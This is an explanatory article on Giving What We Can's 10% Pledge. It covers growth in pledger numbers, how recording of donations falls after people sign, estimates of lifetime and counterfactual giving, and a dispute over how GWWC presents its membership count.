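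GWWC's surveys do not settle the matter either. They mostly asked whether GWWC had changed how much people gave. After the 2020 to 2022 evaluation, Townsend wrote that GWWC had no strong sense of how it had influenced donors' choice of cause. He could think of one relevant question, which asked people to name organisations they probably would not have supported without GWWC. It went to donors without a pledge, and very few answered.

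## How many people have pledged, and do they keep giving?

By early September 2026, 11,222 people had taken the 10% Pledge, according to Giving What We Can (GWWC). In a typical year, fewer than half of them record a donation with GWWC. In 2023, about 35% of those who had signed before that year did so. Some of the rest give without telling GWWC, but its surveys suggest that most of them don't give.

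### Growth since 2009

| Date | Pledgers |
|---|---|
| Launch in 2009 | 23 |
| End of 2011 | 177 |
| January 2013 | 300 |
| September 2020 | 5,000 |
| March 2022 | Over 7,000 |
| August 2025 | 10,000 |
| Early September 2026 | 11,222 |

The earliest entries on the member list in Giving What We Can's *A powerful community of effective givers* date from November 2009 and include Ord, Young, MacAskill, Singer, Pogge and the economist Michael Kremer.

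GWWC gained about 1,200 pledgers a year from 2020 to 2022, but only about 600 in 2023 and 900 in 2024. Whitfield attributed the slump partly to slower growth in the effective altruism movement and partly to GWWC's priorities, since it began to focus on recruiting pledgers only in early 2024. New pledges grew 24% to about 1,080 in 2025, according to GWWC's *2025 Impact evaluation*. The target for 2026 is about 1,500. GWWC's *Announcing our 2026 strategy* gives priority to the United States and Britain for events and press work, and rules out new branches elsewhere.

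GWWC's long-term goal is a million pledgers giving $3 billion a year. At 1,500 new pledgers a year, reaching a million would take more than 650 years. If the number of new pledges grew by 24% every year, GWWC would reach a million around 2050, provided that hardly anyone left.

The money target is less ambitious than the membership target. It works out to $3,000 per pledger, a tenth of a $30,000 income. GWWC thinks pledgers already give close to $3,000 on average, counting those who give nothing.

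### How GWWC learns what pledgers give

GWWC automatically records gifts that pledgers make through its donation platform. Pledgers have to enter any other gifts by hand on their pledge dashboard, a personal page on GWWC's website. The dashboard shows the total of both against the pledger's income.

Nobody audits these records. GWWC can verify gifts made through its own platform, but it relies on pledgers' own reports for the rest. It encourages pledgers to record their gifts but doesn't require it, so a blank year may mean that someone gave nothing or that they didn't record what they gave.

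The records can also overstate giving. A pledger who gives $100 a month directly to a charity can enter this once as a recurring gift. GWWC used to keep adding $100 a month until the pledger cancelled the entry, so someone who stopped giving but forgot to cancel was still recorded as donating. Recurring entries made up about a fifth of the pledge money recorded for 2023 and 2024.

GWWC now counts a recurring entry only if the pledger has confirmed it within the past 12 months. It introduced this rule too late for the 2023–2024 evaluation. Based on a very preliminary analysis, Whitfield thought that applying the rule to the older data could lower the estimate of what pledgers record over a lifetime by 20% or more.

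### How recording falls after people sign

For the 2023–2024 evaluation, Whitfield modelled the share of pledgers who record at least one gift in a given year:

P(t) = c + (y₀ − c)(1 − r)^t

Here t is the number of years since signing, and y₀ is the share who record a gift in their first year, 59.4%. The share then falls towards a floor, c, of 27.8%. The gap between the share and the floor shrinks by 48% each year, the decay rate r.

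| Years since signing (t) | Gap above the floor | Share recording a gift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.6 points | 59.4% |
| 1 | 16.4 points | 44.2% |
| 2 | 8.5 points | 36.3% |
| 5 | 1.2 points | 29.0% |

Four in ten pledgers record no donations in their first year, though some of these are students who owe nothing yet. Most of the later decline happens within two years. People still recording donations after five years seem likely to continue, at least within the ten years the data cover.

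People who signed between 2020 and 2023 and recorded gifts gave an average of $8,491 a year in 2024 dollars, and this average was roughly constant from year to year. New pledgers are about 30 on average, so Whitfield assumed they would have 35 years until retirement.

P(t) sums to about 10.4 over 35 years, so the average pledger records gifts in a little over ten of those years, though some record gifts every year and others never do. Multiplying 10.4 by $8,491 gives about $88,000 in recorded gifts per pledger.

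Whitfield then corrected for gifts missing from the records. GWWC had asked samples of pledgers to check the donations it had recorded for them. Their answers implied that actual giving was 102% of recorded giving among the largest donors, 118% among everyone else, and 114% overall. This correction raises the lifetime estimate to about $100,000.

About two-thirds of that money comes from years with no data, because the oldest pledges in the model had run for only about ten years. If everyone stopped after ten years, the recorded total would be about $29,000 instead of $88,000. Whitfield accepted that recording might fall again later, but the average gift might also rise, as it did among people who signed between 2009 and 2012. Whitfield left those people out of the model as unrepresentative, and assumed that the two possibilities would roughly cancel out.

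### How GWWC's findings changed

GWWC's 2020–2022 evaluation had been more optimistic. Many pledgers stopped recording gifts, but those who continued gave more over time, enough that average giving per pledger stayed level or rose slightly. GWWC's researchers, who had expected a decline, used this result to estimate that a pledger would record about $136,000 over a lifetime, in 2024 dollars.

Whitfield overturned this finding by looking separately at how many people recorded gifts and how much each gave. The average gift rose most clearly among the earliest pledgers. It hardly rose among people who signed from 2020 onwards, so it did little to offset the falling number of donors in the later group. Whitfield stressed that the lower estimate came from better data and a different model, and didn't mean that newer pledgers were less generous than earlier ones.

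Giving What We Can revised its view again in its 2025 evaluation, published in June 2026. It now finds that pledgers drop out faster than it had estimated, but that those who stay give more over time. Its estimate of lifetime giving remains roughly $100,000, so the two revisions seem to have largely offset each other.

The new rule for recurring entries may explain some of the faster attrition, since forgotten entries no longer make lapsed donors look active. The average gift could have grown because salaries rose, or because small donors dropped out first, which would raise the average even if nobody gave more.

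The 2025 evaluation also found that people who complete a Trial Pledge before taking the 10% Pledge are much more likely than the average pledger to keep giving. GWWC therefore more than doubled its estimate of the value of a Trial Pledge, to $5,000. The trial itself may not make people more persistent, since those who found it too hard to give presumably never took the 10% Pledge. Still, the finding fits GWWC's advice that people who are very unsure should start with a trial.

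### Do pledgers without records still give?

Some pledgers give without reporting it. One wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that they had kept the pledge for ten years but had barely reported any gifts. GWWC has said that many of its most engaged pledgers do not record their donations. The surveys suggest that such people are a minority of pledgers without donation records.

In a survey about giving in 2023, GWWC got answers from 48 pledgers who had recorded no gifts for that year. Twenty confirmed they had given nothing to highly effective charities, while the other 28 said they had given. Unrecorded gifts averaged about $4,500 per person across all 48. About 5,300 pledgers had no recorded gifts for 2023, so if the 48 were typical, GWWC's records left out almost $25 million in gifts.

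Whitfield found this implausible. Only about 10% of the non-recorders had answered the survey, compared with 37% of the other pledgers, and people who had kept their promise had more reason to reply. Whitfield emailed 50 of the non-recorders who had not answered and followed up with 25 of them on LinkedIn. All six who gave a figure for their 2023 donations to highly effective charities said zero. Two others said they had given but not how much, and one of them was unsure what share went to highly effective charities.

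Six people are too few to show what share of the group was giving. Even if they were a random sample, the share could have been as high as 46%. Whitfield thought it was much closer to zero, because donors should have been more willing to answer than non-donors.

The two surveys suggest a wide range for the share of pledgers who gave something to highly effective charities in 2023:

| Assumption about non-recorders who did not answer the first survey | Non-recorders who gave | All pledgers who gave |
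|---|---|---|
| None of them gave | About 5% | About 38% |
| They gave as often as the 48 who answered | About 58% | About 73% |

Whitfield favoured the low end and put the share who were giving at about 40%. (One sentence in the evaluation mistakenly gives 40% as the share who may *not* be giving.) The low end is more likely to be right because the follow-up produced no clear case of a substantial unrecorded gift, though this evidence comes from only eight replies.

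The estimate of lifetime giving depends on the same judgement. The 114% correction assumes that GWWC's records are right on average for people who did not answer the survey. GWWC recorded about $33 million a year in pledge donations for 2023 and 2024, excluding its very largest donors. If pledgers gave another $25 million a year that GWWC did not record, the correction would have to be about 175%, and the average pledger would give roughly $150,000 over a lifetime.

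None of these figures measures the share of people who keep the pledge. Pledgers may give unevenly from year to year, and most respondents to the follow-up survey said they intended to give later or had lacked income in 2023. But a single $20 gift is enough to count someone as a donor for the year. GWWC says it has no reliable estimate of how many people are fulfilling the pledge. Whitfield thought it possible that a meaningful proportion of those who gave nothing in 2023 no longer intended to give.

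### The dispute over the headline count

Vasco Grilo, who has published his own analyses of GWWC's impact, thinks GWWC's membership figures give the wrong impression. In April 2024 he wrote to GWWC's staff that 35% of pledgers, including Trial pledgers, had recorded no donations by February 2023. Leaving out recent pledgers hardly changed the figure. About 44% had recorded less than $100 a year. He asked GWWC to make this clear on its website.

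Grilo raised the matter publicly 14 months later, when the website described a "strong giving community" of 10,957 people. Grilo argued that words such as "community" and "pledging" would lead readers to infer that the vast majority were keeping their promises, and suggested saying only that 9,840 people had pledged to give at least 10%.

GWWC replied that its statement was accurate because the website gave the number of people who had taken pledges, not how many were reporting or fulfilling them. It also saw no reason to think a typical reader would assume 90% of pledgers were giving.

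The exchange made one person who had pledged in 2018 want to leave GWWC, though not to stop giving. They felt that GWWC took too much credit for members' donations. Grilo disagreed and thought GWWC's estimates of its own impact were fair on this point.

In June 2026, Giving What We Can still described itself as a "12,561 strong giving community", made up of 11,028 lifetime members and 1,533 Trial pledgers. That is a fair count of signatures but a poor guide to how many people are giving, because the lifetime members include retired people who may have stopped giving and at least one person who has died.

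People who stop giving also seldom resign. GWWC gained roughly 1,500 new pledgers over 2023 and 2024 combined, but its total rose by 1,347, so allowing for rounding, between 50 and 250 people probably left. Thousands of pledgers recorded no donations in those two years.

GWWC invites readers of its main pledge page to join "the 11,222 individuals who are living up to their values". Its defence does not cover this claim, which is about what pledgers do. GWWC does not have the evidence to make the claim, and its own surveys suggest that it is untrue of many pledgers.

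### How much giving each pledge causes

Much of the $100,000 that an average pledger gives would have gone to charity anyway. GWWC estimates that each new pledge causes about $15,000 of additional giving to highly effective charities. Whitfield reached this figure by adjusting the recorded total in four steps:

| Step | Amount per pledge |
|---|---|
| Recorded gifts over a lifetime | $88,199 |
| Discount future gifts by 3.5% a year | $53,445 |
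| Add unrecorded gifts (114%) | $60,960 |
| Keep only gifts to highly effective charities (77%) | $47,192 |
| Keep only gifts that GWWC caused (33%) | $15,446 |

The discount reflects the view that charities can do more with money now than with the same amount later. Whitfield counted a charity as highly effective if GWWC listed it on its platform, an impact-focused evaluator recommended it, or it played an important part in promoting effective giving.

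The last step reduces the estimate the most and is the hardest to check. GWWC asked pledgers how much they would have given if they had never heard of it, which is hard to know. Whitfield assumed that GWWC had half as much influence on people who did not answer as on those who did. With more pessimistic assumptions throughout, the value of a pledge falls to about $5,800.

Giving What We Can kept the $15,000 estimate in 2025 despite major changes to its model. It advises groups to credit themselves with $10,000 for each pledger they recruit. The other $5,000 is for GWWC's later work helping people keep the pledge.

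In *Giving multiplier of Giving What We Can*, Grilo valued a pledge higher, at between $21,400 and $24,000, using models in which average giving changes with the number of years since signing.
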